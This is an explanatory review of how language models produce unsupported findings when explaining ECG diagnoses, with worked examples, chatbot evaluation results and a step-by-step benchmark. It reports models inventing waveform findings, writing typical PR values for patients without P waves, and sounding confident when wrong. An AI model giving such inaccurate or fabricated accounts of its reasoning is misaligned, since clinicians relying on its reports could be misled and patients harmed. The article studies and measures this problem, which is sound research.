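# Unsupported findings in language-model explanations of ECGs, and the use of retrieval and verification against them

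## Reading an ECG, and what makes a stated finding unsupported

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from the skin. Doctors use it to find rhythm disturbances, slow or blocked conduction, and damage to the heart muscle. Language models can now take an ECG as input and write a diagnosis with reasons for it. When a clinician checks those reasons against the tracing, some turn out to be false. For example, the explanation may mention a wave that is not there or describe a normal interval as long.

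### What the recording contains

A standard ECG recording lasts ten seconds. A technician attaches ten wires to the limbs and chest, and the machine uses them to produce twelve leads, each of which records the heart's electrical activity along one direction. The six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) record it in a vertical plane, and the six chest leads (V1 to V6) in a horizontal one. Current moving towards a lead's electrode produces an upward deflection, and current moving away produces a downward one.

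The leads face different walls of the heart, so the leads that show an abnormality help locate it. *Robust and Accurate Anomaly Detection in ECG Artifacts* groups leads II, III and aVF as viewing the inferior wall; I, aVL, V5 and V6 the lateral wall; V1 and V2 the septum between the two lower chambers; and V3 and V4 the anterior wall. A statement such as "there is ST elevation" is therefore incomplete unless it names a lead.

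ECG paper moves at 25 mm per second, and 1 mV moves the pen 10 mm, according to StatPearls (2026), an online reference for clinicians. Each small square is 1 mm by 1 mm, so its width represents 40 ms and its height represents 0.1 mV.

Each normal heartbeat leaves the same sequence of marks. The P wave comes from the electrical activation of the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall narrow spike, comes from the activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and body. The T wave comes from the ventricles' electrical recovery. The ST segment lies between the QRS complex and the T wave, and is normally flat and level with the baseline. Readers usually measure its height at the J point, where the QRS complex ends.

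Three intervals describe the timing. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. It includes a delay at the atrioventricular (AV) node, which relays the signal from the upper chambers to the lower ones. The QRS duration is the width of the QRS complex. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave.

An ECG finding is a feature stated to be present in the recording, such as a long PR interval or ST elevation in lead V2. A criterion is a rule that links a measurement to a finding or a diagnosis. Most numerical criteria are simple to state, but nearly all have conditions attached.

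### Four thresholds and their conditions

A PR interval above 200 ms marks first-degree AV block, a slowing of conduction between the upper and lower chambers of the heart. The American definition in Guideline Central's *Evaluation and Management of Patients with Bradycardia and Cardiac Conduction Delay* also requires each P wave to lead to a QRS complex. *RAG-TRACE* (Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini, 2026), a study of ECG reports written using stored criteria, sets the limit at 200 ms or more, so an interval of exactly 200 ms counts as first-degree AV block in that study but not under the guideline.

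A QRS complex must be at least 120 ms wide for a diagnosis of complete bundle branch block, a failure of one of the two main conduction branches in the ventricles. Surawicz, Childers and colleagues give this threshold in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram Part III*, a 2009 statement by three American heart organisations, and regard anything above 110 ms as abnormal in people over 16. Width alone does not establish the block. Right bundle branch block, for example, also requires a particular double-peaked shape in V1 or V2 and a wide S wave (the downward stroke after the main peak) in leads I and V6.

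The QT interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so readers correct it for heart rate before comparing it with a limit. The most common correction, which Bazett published in 1920 from measurements of 39 young people, is

QTc = QT / √RR,

where RR is the time between successive beats in seconds. A QT of 380 ms stays at 380 ms when the heart beats 60 times a minute and becomes 491 ms at 100 beats a minute. Rautaharju, Surawicz and Gettes, in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram Part IV*, treat a corrected value of 460 ms or more in women, or 450 ms or more in men, as prolonged. They also recommend against Bazett's formula, since its results still rise with heart rate and may be well off when the heart is fast, and against any correction at all when the time between beats varies widely, as it often does in atrial fibrillation. The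 formula remains in use regardless, and it is the one in RAG-TRACE.

The last of the four is a voltage. The Sokolow–Lyon criterion adds the depth of the S wave in V1 to the height of the R wave (the upward peak of the QRS complex) in V5 or V6, whichever is taller. A sum of at least 35 mm, or 3.5 mV, suggests left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickened main pumping chamber. LITFL's *ECG criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy* reports that in the 1949 study behind the criterion, 48 of 147 patients with presumed hypertrophy reached that sum, compared with none of 151 healthy controls. A later autopsy comparison also found no false positives, but the criterion detected only 22% of the true cases. A high sum therefore supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, and a normal sum is only weak evidence against it.

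### Three ways of giving a model an ECG

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images or signals as input. The form in which it receives an ECG recording affects what it can accurately report.

The simplest form is a picture of the tracing. Cardiologists read ECGs this way, and clinics with older machines often have only the picture because the equipment cannot export its data. Pictures lose precision, however. At the standard paper speed, PR intervals of 196 ms and 204 ms differ by a fifth of a millimetre, a difference that can easily be lost when the image is scanned or shrunk. *Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (Han, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of input formats, also cites suspicions that plotting choices significantly affect what a model can read from the image.

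The recorded voltages can also go in directly, through an encoder. This is a neural network that compresses thousands of samples into a vector, a list of numbers that the language model receives alongside the question. In the set-up that Han and colleagues tested, the whole recording ends up occupying a single position in the prompt, the space of roughly one word. A vector like that may keep what separates one diagnosis from another and lose the width of a particular P wave. Preparation of the signal removes things as well. Han and colleagues cut recordings into five-second pieces and rescaled each signal to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling keeps the shape of the waves and discards their size in millivolts, without which nobody can compute a Sokolow–Lyon sum. (They also tested a variant that turns the waveform into a string of symbols, which did best in their comparison of text generation.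 Despite the name, it is a compressed signal, and it went through the same rescaling.)

The third form is a text list of measurements, such as PR 182 ms and QRS 94 ms. The numbers reach the model intact, so thresholds are easy to apply. But the model receives only what an earlier program measured. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review by Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), makes this point about conventional ECG software, which extracts selected features and applies fixed rules to them. A notch in an R wave is lost if the program has no field for notches. The program's mistakes also reach the model. The end of the T wave is often hard to locate, and Rautaharju and colleagues call it essential that a person visually confirm any long QT interval a computer reports.

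### Four kinds of error

A rationale is the text a model generates to explain its diagnosis. There are four kinds of errors in rationales or related to them, and a method that removes one kind may not affect the others.

The most familiar kind of unsupported finding is a wrong diagnosis, such as atrial fibrillation in a patient whose rhythm is normal. Ordinary accuracy scores count only these errors.

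A hallucinated finding is a waveform feature that appears in the model's explanation but not in the recording. For example, the explanation may include ST elevation in V2 when the ST segment in that lead is flat. A real abnormality attributed to the wrong lead also counts, because the recording does not show it in that lead.

A model can misapply a threshold even when the measurement is accurate. It can call a QRS duration of 104 ms "at least 120 ms", use the women's QT limit for a man, or correct the QT interval in atrial fibrillation, where the correction is unreliable. It can also diagnose a condition from a threshold alone when more evidence is needed, such as diagnosing left bundle branch block from a wide QRS complex without mentioning its shape.

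Finally, a sentence can be medically correct but irrelevant to the patient. For example, "A raised troponin supports a diagnosis of infarction" is correct, but an ECG does not measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Irankhah and colleagues list similar criteria that no ECG measurement can test, including potassium level, heart wall thickness and treatment with the drug digoxin. Such sentences are useful in a textbook, but in a rationale they take the place of evidence, and a hurried reader may mistake them for it.

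The last three kinds all produce unsupported claims, which are stated findings or applied criteria that the patient's recording or measurements do not bear out, or that nobody can check against them. "Unsupported" is broader than "false" because it includes claims that may be true, such as one about potassium that a blood test might well confirm.

### How a right diagnosis can carry false reasons

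A correct ECG diagnosis is weak evidence that a model had the right reasons, because a diagnosis is one choice from a fairly short list and a model can make that choice on evidence it never states. Shaulian and colleagues describe a 2019 network that detected weak pumping of the left ventricle from the ECG alone. It scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although by their account a human reader cannot extract that information from the same tracing. No standard criterion describes what the network picked up. A language model built on such a network could give the right diagnosis and then explain it with textbook features the patient's ECG lacks.

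More commonly, a model states an unsupported finding because it is typical of the diagnosis. Infarction of the inferior wall raises the ST segment in the leads that face that wall and, according to StatPearls, often but not always lowers it in leads I and aVL, which view the heart from the opposite side. A model may recognise the infarction correctly and add "with reciprocal ST depression in I and aVL" because descriptions of inferior infarction usually include the phrase. The addition will be true for many patients, but for the rest it is a hallucinated finding in an otherwise correct report, and a reader cannot tell from the wording which reports contain the error.

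An explanation is plausible if it fits the diagnosis and agrees with medical knowledge, which a cardiologist can judge without seeing the ECG. It is grounded if each claim can be traced to the lead, wave or measurement that makes it true, so checking this requires the recording. A rough test is to imagine using the same explanation for another patient with the same diagnosis. If every sentence would still seem correct, the explanation probably contains little that came from the first patient.

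*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is a step-by-step test for ECG models, built on a related distinction between medical knowledge and perception. A model can know that first-degree AV block requires a long PR interval without being able to see that a particular patient's PR interval is long. The researchers attribute much of this problem to training on explanations that other language models wrote without access to the ECG signal.

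Checking a rationale against the ECG cannot show whether it describes how the model reached its answer. A model might cite a long PR interval that is present on the ECG after choosing the diagnosis on some other basis. Such a rationale is grounded in the sense that matters to a clinician verifying the report, even if it poorly describes how the model reached the diagnosis.

### A worked example

Take an invented patient, a man of 58, with these measurements.

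| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | 75 beats per minute (RR 0.8 s) |
| P waves | One before every QRS complex |
| PR interval | 224 ms |
| QRS duration | 96 ms |
| QT interval | 380 ms |
| QTc (Bazett) | 425 ms |
| ST level in V2, at the J point | 0.02 mV |
| S wave in V1 plus R wave in V5 | 2.7 mV |

A model gives the diagnosis "first-degree AV block", which is correct, and supports it with five sentences.

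| Sentence in the rationale | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The PR interval is 224 ms, which exceeds 200 ms." | Supported | The value is right and the criterion is met. |
| "There is ST elevation in lead V2." | Contradicted | The segment is almost level. For a man of 40 or older the limit in V2 is 0.2 mV. This is a hallucinated finding. |
| "The QTc of 425 ms is prolonged." | Contradicted | The value is right, but the limit for men is 450 ms. This is a misapplied threshold. |
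| "Drug toxicity can lengthen the PR interval." | Untestable | True in general, but the measurements include nothing about drugs. |
| "The P waves are notched in lead II." | Untestable | The table has no entry for P-wave shape. |

An accuracy score gives this answer full marks, even though only the sentence about the PR interval supports the diagnosis. The invented ST elevation could harm the patient, because ST elevation is a sign of acute infarction and might lead to urgent treatment.

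Of the two untestable sentences, the one about the man's drugs cannot be checked against any ECG, but anyone with the tracing could check the one about the notched P wave by looking at lead II. The verdict on the notch therefore depends partly on the table, and a richer set of measurements would change it to "supported" or "contradicted". The rationale's error rate is 40% if only contradicted sentences count as errors and 80% if all unsupported sentences do. Two studies could report either figure for the same text, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows what evidence the checker had and how it treated claims it could not test.

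### Remedies, judges and the two datasets

Retrieval augmentation means fetching texts or similar cases and adding them to the model's prompt before it writes. For the invented patient, a retrieved passage giving the QTc limit for men might have prevented the claim of a long QT interval. It would not obviously have prevented the claim of ST elevation, because that error did not come from misunderstanding a rule.

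A verifier is a program or second model that checks a draft and can reject, delete or return parts of it. A verifier made of fixed rules, which always gives the same result for the same input, is called a deterministic check. One such rule would compare 425 with 450 and delete the sentence. Self-correction is a loop in which the system revises its own draft after a check fails. The loop can correct only the errors that the check detects, so if nothing measures the P wave's shape, the claim of a notch stays in the draft through every revision.

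A model judge is a language model used to score another model's text, usually against a reference answer. Model judges are popular because they are cheap and can score free-form text. Oh and colleagues object that the judge scores the text without access to the ECG, and that a language model has often written the reference answer as well. A high score then shows only that the text resembles other text of its kind. The objection is weaker when the reference contains the patient's actual measurements, but even then the judge can catch only errors that the reference covers.

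Most of the research uses two public collections of 12-lead ECGs. PTB-XL has 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients, with diagnostic labels in five broad classes: normal, myocardial infarction, ST or T-wave change, conduction disturbance and hypertrophy. A companion release, PTB-XL+, provides measurements that several ECG programs computed from the same recordings. MIMIC-IV-ECG contains diagnostic ECGs matched to MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified American hospital records.

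Labels in public collections like these typically give only the diagnosis. Oh and colleagues point out that the labels lack the exact wave boundaries and interval measurements needed to check whether a stated finding is true. To grade a rationale sentence by sentence, researchers must first produce that evidence with measurement software or by having clinicians re-examine the tracings.

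## General chatbots reading ECG images

Several groups of clinicians have tested how well general chatbots read ECG images. Most scored only the answers, so their results show how often a chatbot gets a finding wrong. Two groups also checked whether the reasons the chatbots gave were true.

Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, tested five models in March 2026 through their ordinary websites. They uploaded 13 ECGs and asked seven questions about each: heart rate, rhythm, electrical axis (the overall direction of the current through the ventricles), P waves and PR interval, QRS width, ST segment and T wave, and QTc. Every question except heart rate had a fixed set of answers, such as "narrow" or "wide" for the QRS complex. They submitted each ECG to each model five times, using a new conversation each time.

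| Model | Correct on the six menu questions | Correct on ST segment and T wave | Mean heart-rate error (beats per minute) | Agreement between runs (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4% | 27.7% | 14.8 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 41.5% | 17.5 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 20.0% | 19.2 | 0.73 |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.2% | 20.0% | 46.7 | 0.20 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 64.9% | 36.9% | 31.7 | 0.03 |
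| Always the commonest answer | 75.6% | 61.5% | – | – |

The bottom row shows the score from always choosing the most common answer without looking at the ECG. This method gets 75.6% right because most of the 13 ECGs were normal on any given question. No model reached that score overall, but ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat this method on QRS width, with about 90% correct against 84.6%. A wide QRS complex is visible in any single lead. The ST segment is harder because a reader has to judge differences of a millimetre or less and compare them across leads. For heart rate, an error of 15 beats per minute is enough to make a normal rate of 90 look like a fast rate of 105.

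### Why repeatable answers were not better answers

The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how consistently a model gives the same answer when shown the same ECG again. It is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance, given how often the model uses each answer. Kappa does not depend on whether the answers are correct. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model and the least accurate, so it often repeated the same mistake across runs.

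ERNIE 5.0 had the highest accuracy but a kappa of almost zero, which suggests that its answers hardly depended on which ECG it received. Because 11 of the 13 rhythms were regular, a model that answered "regular" to the rhythm question four times out of five, regardless of the image, would be right about 71% of the time and have a kappa near zero. Much of ERNIE's accuracy may come from this kind of guessing.

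Kappa has a known flaw on imbalanced sets like this one, where a few disagreements can lower it sharply. ChatGPT-5.3 got 83.1% of the rhythm answers right but had a kappa of only 0.13, and Stelling and colleagues think the flaw may partly explain such results.

Thirteen recordings are too few to show much about which model is better. Only one had ST elevation and one had ST depression. A model that misreads a single ECG on all five runs loses almost 8 percentage points on that question. Stelling and colleagues treated the 13 ECGs as the independent cases and put the uncertainty at about 24 points either way for a score near 50%. The repeated runs help measure consistency, but they add no new patients. The reference answers are also less reliable than in some other studies because Stelling and colleagues, who work in nuclear medicine, health management and plastic surgery, reviewed existing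 clinical readings themselves.

*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) also used repeated runs, but with a firmer standard for judging the answers. Its 36 ECGs came from patients sent for emergency angiography, an X-ray examination that shows whether a heart artery is blocked, and 24 of them had a blockage. Each model read every ECG five times in February 2026, and the majority answer counted. ChatGPT 5.2 missed 11 of the 24 blockages and Gemini 3 Pro missed 10. Queen of Hearts, a neural network trained for this one task, missed one, but wrongly reported a blockage in four of the 12 patients without one.

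Agreement between runs was moderate for ChatGPT (kappa 0.49) and low for Gemini (0.24). Five emergency specialists were not obviously more consistent. They agreed with one another at 0.40, and their majority vote missed eight blockages. Akar and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, with more worrying results. Gemini's confidence averaged 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, so a doctor could not have used it to spot the errors.

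### False descriptions behind right answers

The first detailed check of a chatbot's reasons dates from early 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4. In *Assessing the performance of zero-shot visual question answering*, Seki, Kawazoe and colleagues (2025) asked it to sort 928 ECG images into four groups: normal, abnormal heartbeat, acute infarction and old infarction. They gave it no worked examples first, which is what "zero-shot" means. It chose the right group about 30% of the time.

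Cardiologists then went through the text that ChatGPT had produced with each answer and checked three things separately. They asked whether its general medical statements were correct, whether its description matched the picture, and whether its choice followed logically from what it had written. Errors in medical knowledge and logic were infrequent. Most errors were in the description. On abnormal ECGs ChatGPT usually left the abnormality out, and on normal ones it often described abnormalities that were not there. Such false descriptions remained common even where ChatGPT had picked the right group. (Oh and colleagues later built a benchmark that tests the stages of a reading one at a time.)

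Seki and colleagues suggest that retrieval augmentation might reduce these errors. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because ChatGPT rarely lacked medical knowledge. They also suggest giving the model structured data extracted from the ECG by another program, which addresses the weak stage more directly.

Newer models did not do much better on the same image collection. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to say whether each ECG showed an acute infarction and to explain why. An emergency physician and a cardiologist graded a sample of the explanations.

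| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Completely incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (40 explanations) | 2 | 15 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (37 explanations) | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The researchers deliberately drew similar numbers of right and wrong answers, so these are not error rates for everyday use. Twenty of GPT-4o's 40 answers were right, but only two of its explanations were fully correct, so at least 18 of the 20 right answers came with a flawed explanation. By the same calculation, at least eight of Gemini's 20 right answers did too.

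### The trace or the text

An ECG printout often includes the machine's measurements and a suggested diagnosis. A chatbot could repeat this text and appear to have interpreted the waves. Lee and colleagues raised this possibility and cropped their images to only the waveform area.

On the cropped images, GPT-4o detected 36% of the 239 acute infarctions. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97%, but only because it labelled nearly every recording an infarction, including 94% of the 689 that did not show an acute one. Overall accuracy was 66% for GPT-4o and 30% for Gemini, against 97% for ECG Buddy, a commercial program built to analyse ECG images. Four of the study's six authors work for the company that makes ECG Buddy, one of them as its chief executive. This is a reason to check ECG Buddy's accuracy independently, but it does little to explain the chatbots' scores.

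Lee and colleagues conclude that general chatbots may rely mainly on annotations and labels. Their experiment cannot settle this because it did not compare the cropped images with the uncropped ones. It shows that the two models read traces badly without printed text, but not whether they would have done better with it. Other researchers have tested what a model writes when the image is blank.

*How well do large language models interpret ECGs?* (Kamalanathan, 2026) reports much more favourable results than other studies. Two reviewers scored the models' answers on 70 ECGs from a series of teaching books, using a scale from 1 to 7 and the books' diagnoses as the reference. Gemini averaged 6.1, ChatGPT-4o 6.0 and Claude 5.4, but all three were weak on the electrical axis and on bundle branch block. Teaching cases tend to be clear examples, and some of these may have been in the models' training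 data along with the answers. A generous scoring scale could also account for part of the difference.

### Long intervals and small pictures

Hospital recordings are a harder test. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in July and August 2025. The test used 70 ECGs from consecutive patients on a heart rhythm ward, with the machine's measurements removed. The prompt included the paper speed and an instruction to work through the leads one by one.

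| Abnormality | ECGs that had it | Found by the weakest and the best chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree AV block (long PR interval) | 9 | 0 to 2 |
| Long QTc | 22 | 0 to 10 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | 0 to 1 |
| ST change suggesting poor blood supply | 14 | 0 to 3 |

The chatbots mostly answered "no" to questions about abnormalities. ChatGPT-5 answered "no" on AV block for all 70 patients, so it was 87% accurate on that question but missed every case. Its accuracy over all nine questions was 78.3%, the highest of the six chatbots and slightly below the 79% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. ChatGPT-4, however, reported a conduction block in the ventricles in 41 of the 45 patients who had none. It may have failed to allow for the ward's ECG print speed of 50 mm per second, twice the standard, which makes every QRS complex look twice as wide as usual.

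Soubh and colleagues suggest that the models missed the intervals because detail was lost before they analysed the images. A chatbot typically shrinks an uploaded picture, or divides it into patches and compresses each one, which may erase a difference of a millimetre. The cardiologists who set the reference answers measured the intervals on the full-sized images. Soubh and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by giving the models enlarged sections of the same ECGs.

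The explanation is reasonable for a borderline PR interval, but it does not fit the atrial fibrillation results. In atrial fibrillation, the QRS complexes, the tallest marks on the page, come at irregular intervals. That pattern should remain visible in a much smaller image, but the chatbots missed it almost every time.

Another study suggests that shrinking the images matters even less. In *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*, Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026) reduced ECG images to 908 by 1,280 pixels and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on them to separate normal from abnormal. On 1,488 new images, the networks scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on the same images. The reduced images therefore still contained most of the information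 the task required, although the chatbots may have shrunk them further.

Image resolution and the prompt both limit that comparison. With two columns of leads side by side, each pixel in these images covers about 8 ms or more, which could hide a borderline PR interval, although sorting normal from abnormal does not usually depend on a few milliseconds. The prompt asked only for a label and a confidence score, which left no room for a written analysis. In the blocked-artery study, the prompt also asked for a short summary of the findings, and ChatGPT 5.2 scored 0.81 on the same scale. That study had a different task and only 36 ECGs, but the label-only result may understate what GPT-5.2 could do.

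### A PR interval of 160 ms

The newest general models tested in these studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, compared them with a small model of their own on 79,981 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG. They drew each ECG on standard grid paper, with the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves in different colours.

| Model | Mean heart-rate error (beats per minute) | Mean PR error (ms) |
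|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.0 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5 | 24.8 |
| Claude 4 | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.4 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9 | 24.0 |

The newer GPT and Claude models roughly halved the heart-rate error of their predecessors, but their PR-interval error stayed the same. Gao and colleagues built a system on a general model with only 2 billion parameters. Before they trained the model further on ECGs, its PR-interval error was 24.9 ms, about the same as that of the largest systems.

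The condensed reports that Gao and colleagues print for two patients suggest why the models' average errors in the table are nearly equal. The first patient had atrial fibrillation, in which there are no P waves and therefore no PR interval to measure. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, all reported a normal sinus origin and a PR interval of about 160 ms. The second patient had a PR interval of about 204 ms, and all four models again gave 160 ms, a typical healthy value. If models usually write a typical value instead of measuring, they would make similar errors on average.

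Two cases chosen by the developers of a competing model are weak evidence for this, but the first clearly shows a hallucinated finding. The models reported an interval that starts with a P wave, although the patient had no P waves. Lost resolution is a poor explanation for this error because the picture used colour to mark P waves.

Gao and colleagues also state that the Claude, GPT and Qwen models hallucinated between 63% and 72% of their claims. They do not define a hallucinated claim, so nobody can compare that figure with the clinicians' gradings of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their count of missed findings is easier to interpret. In PTB-XL recordings with 2,569 instances of important abnormalities, such as atrial fibrillation and ST elevation, Claude Opus 4.7 found 9.6% of them, GPT-5.4 found 7.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 5.1%.

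## A step-by-step exam for ECG models: ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark

Grading explanations by hand, as the doctors in Lee and colleagues' study did, is slow. Oh and colleagues replaced open-ended explanations with an exam. In ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark, a model first gives a diagnosis and then answers questions about each finding that the diagnosis depends on. It must say whether the finding is present, where it appears and, for some findings, how large it is. Every question has a fixed answer that the researchers computed from the recording. They adapted the format from a similar exam for models that read chest X-rays.

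Using a language model as the judge would be simpler, but such a judge often has no measurements to check a claim against. In *ECG-LLM* (2026), for example, the judge compares a model's answer with the correct diagnostic statements.

### Building the answer key

Oh and colleagues wrote a program to produce the wave boundaries and intervals that public ECG labels lack. A neural network processes each lead separately and labels every moment as P wave, QRS complex, T wave or background. Fixed rules then correct its output by allowing one T wave per beat and accepting a wave only if it appears at about the same time in at least four of the 12 leads. The program also searches again for P waves that no QRS complex follows, because networks often miss them. Such P waves are essential for diagnosing the more severe AV blocks, in which some or all signals from the upper chambers never reach the lower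 ones.

On held-out recordings that experts had marked by hand, the program found every QRS complex and about 98% of the P waves. But the test counted a wave boundary as correct if it fell within 150 ms of the expert's mark, which is longer than a normal QRS complex lasts. An error of that size could turn a normal PR interval into a long one, and the exam's answer ranges for QRS duration are only 10 ms wide. The scores therefore don't show that the program measures the waves precisely enough. Better evidence comes from two physicians who took the exam without seeing the program's output. They chose the same measurement range as the answer key on 92.6% to 100% of the questions, depending on the physician and the dataset.

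The program calculates intervals, wave heights, ST levels and the electrical axis from the wave boundaries, and it classifies the shape of each QRS complex. It then applies thresholds to turn these measurements into findings. For example, it reports "prolonged PR interval" if the PR interval is above 200 ms in most beats.

A logic diagram for each of 17 diagnoses then specifies which combinations of findings confirm the diagnosis and which rule it out. The diagnoses include AV blocks, bundle branch blocks, hypertrophy, early beats, infarction and poor blood supply to the heart muscle. Some can be confirmed in only one way, while left ventricular hypertrophy can be confirmed in seven. Oh and colleagues based the diagrams on authoritative sources such as a standard textbook, and three specialists in internal medicine checked them.

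The researchers aimed for 100 patients with each diagnosis and 100 without it from each of PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG, and ended up with over 6,400 cases. Rare conditions fell well short of the target, and PTB-XL supplied only three cases of second-degree AV block and nine of third-degree. The researchers kept a recording only if the dataset's label agreed with their program's diagnosis. The three specialists then checked 143 cases, about one from each dataset for each route through the diagrams, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand under the specialists' supervision.

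During this review they removed borderline recordings. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it excludes the cases in which a good reader would express doubt. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the exam cannot test whether a model recognises ambiguity. Because of the removals, the models' scores also reflect performance on comparatively clear ECGs.

### Four findings for one diagnosis

Suppose a patient has complete left bundle branch block. The first question is whether the ECG suggests this diagnosis, and the exam continues whether or not the model answers correctly.

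The model next chooses which criterion to check from a list. The correct choice is a long QRS duration. Some of the wrong options come from the same clinical category. Others are findings in this patient's ECG that are unrelated to bundle branch block, so a model cannot succeed by picking whatever is visible.

The model then answers whether the QRS duration is long on this ECG. If it answers yes, it has to pick a segment of the ten-second recording where the wide complex appears, and the range that contains the measured width. For findings that belong to particular leads, it also has to pick the leads. Finally, it decides whether the findings so far are enough to make the diagnosis. A wide QRS complex alone is not enough for left bundle branch block, so the correct answer is that more findings are needed.

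The same sequence of criterion, finding, location and decision repeats for three more findings. After the notched R waves, the model should finally confirm the diagnosis. By then it has answered 19 questions after the opening one. Oh and colleagues illustrate their scoring with an imaginary model that makes several mistakes.

| Finding | What the imaginary model gets right | Depth |
|---|---|---|
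| Long QRS duration | The criterion, the finding and the segment, but not the measurement range | 2.5 |
| S waves that dominate V1 and V2 | Everything | 4 |
| Upright QRS complexes with no initial downward stroke in the lateral leads | The criterion only | 1 |
| Notched R waves in the lateral leads | The criterion and the finding, but not the leads | 2 |

Depth is the average number of steps, out of four, that a model completes before its first error on a finding. Location counts as one step, and a model that answers only some of the location questions correctly gets a fraction of that step. After an error, the researchers put the correct answers into the prompt and move on to the next finding, so a mistake on one finding does not affect the scores on later ones. The imaginary model's depth is 2.375.

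Hard completion is the percentage of cases in which a model answers every question in the chain correctly. The imaginary model fails this case at the QRS measurement, even if it answers every later question correctly. Soft completion scores the same chains more leniently, so it is never lower than hard completion.

The other two scores concern the diagnosis. Initial accuracy is the percentage of opening questions that the model answers correctly. To measure accuracy with the correct reasoning supplied, the researchers give the model all the correct answers before the final decision and ask only for that decision. Comparing the two shows whether a model can use good evidence when it has it.

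Gemini-3-Flash, a general model from Google, compares each reply with the answer key, so a correct answer in different words still counts. This makes it a model judge, but its task is narrow because the correct answer is already fixed. (Gemini-3-Flash also took the exam itself.)

### High diagnostic scores and few complete chains

*ECG-R1*, a model trained on explanations that follow measured features and textbook thresholds, had an initial accuracy of 85.9% on PTB-XL, but its hard completion was 6.4%. GEM, also trained to connect its answers to measured features, had an initial accuracy of 84.4%. General models had much lower initial accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash scored 63.7%, while always answering "no" would score 55.4%. The best soft completion of any model was only about 11%.

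ECG-R1 also does well on some ordinary tests. *LEAP-LLM* (Agarwal, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 84.5% and 90.4% on multiple-choice questions about abnormalities from two ECG collections, G12EC and CSN. But *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored only 47.1% and 44.9% on tests with the same names. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain the gap, which is a reason not to rely on any single published score.

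Wang and colleagues also tested newer general models. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash scored between 57.9% and 60.2% on the two tests, ahead of ECG-R1 in the same comparison. These tests grade only the final answer, so they don't measure how well the newer models would do when questioned about each finding.

To check whether the exam was reasonable, Oh and colleagues gave it to two physicians, a general practitioner (Physician A) and a specialist in internal medicine (Physician B). The physicians and three models answered the same cases, one for each route through the diagrams, with 73 from PTB-XL and 74 from MIMIC-IV-ECG. The PTB-XL results were as follows.

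| Reader | Initial accuracy | Hard completion | Soft completion | Depth (0 to 4) | Accuracy with the correct reasoning supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 79.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.15 | 53.4% |
| ECG-R1 | 84.9% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 1.68 | 21.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.1% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 1.86 | 94.5% |
| Physician A | 86.3% | 56.2% | 58.9% | 3.47 | 72.6% |
| Physician B | 86.3% | 71.2% | 76.7% | 3.73 | 89.0% |

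ECG-R1 answered the opening question correctly in 62 of 73 cases, and each physician did so in 63. But ECG-R1 completed six chains without an error, while the physicians completed 41 and 52. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the physicians' hard completion was 51.4% and 75.7%, and no model exceeded 6.8%.

The exam does not match how experienced clinicians usually work. They may skip the rest once one unmistakable finding has convinced them, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the exam penalises this shortcut. The penalty probably explains little of the gap, though, because the physicians followed the same protocol and still completed more than half of the chains. The models were also instructed to finalise a diagnosis only when the evidence was sufficient, and otherwise to ask for further findings.

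### How errors compound

Hard completion exaggerates differences between readers because one mistake fails the whole chain. If a reader answers each question correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability of answering n questions correctly is pⁿ. Oh and colleagues put the average chain at roughly eight questions, which gives

0.70⁸ ≈ 0.06 and 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

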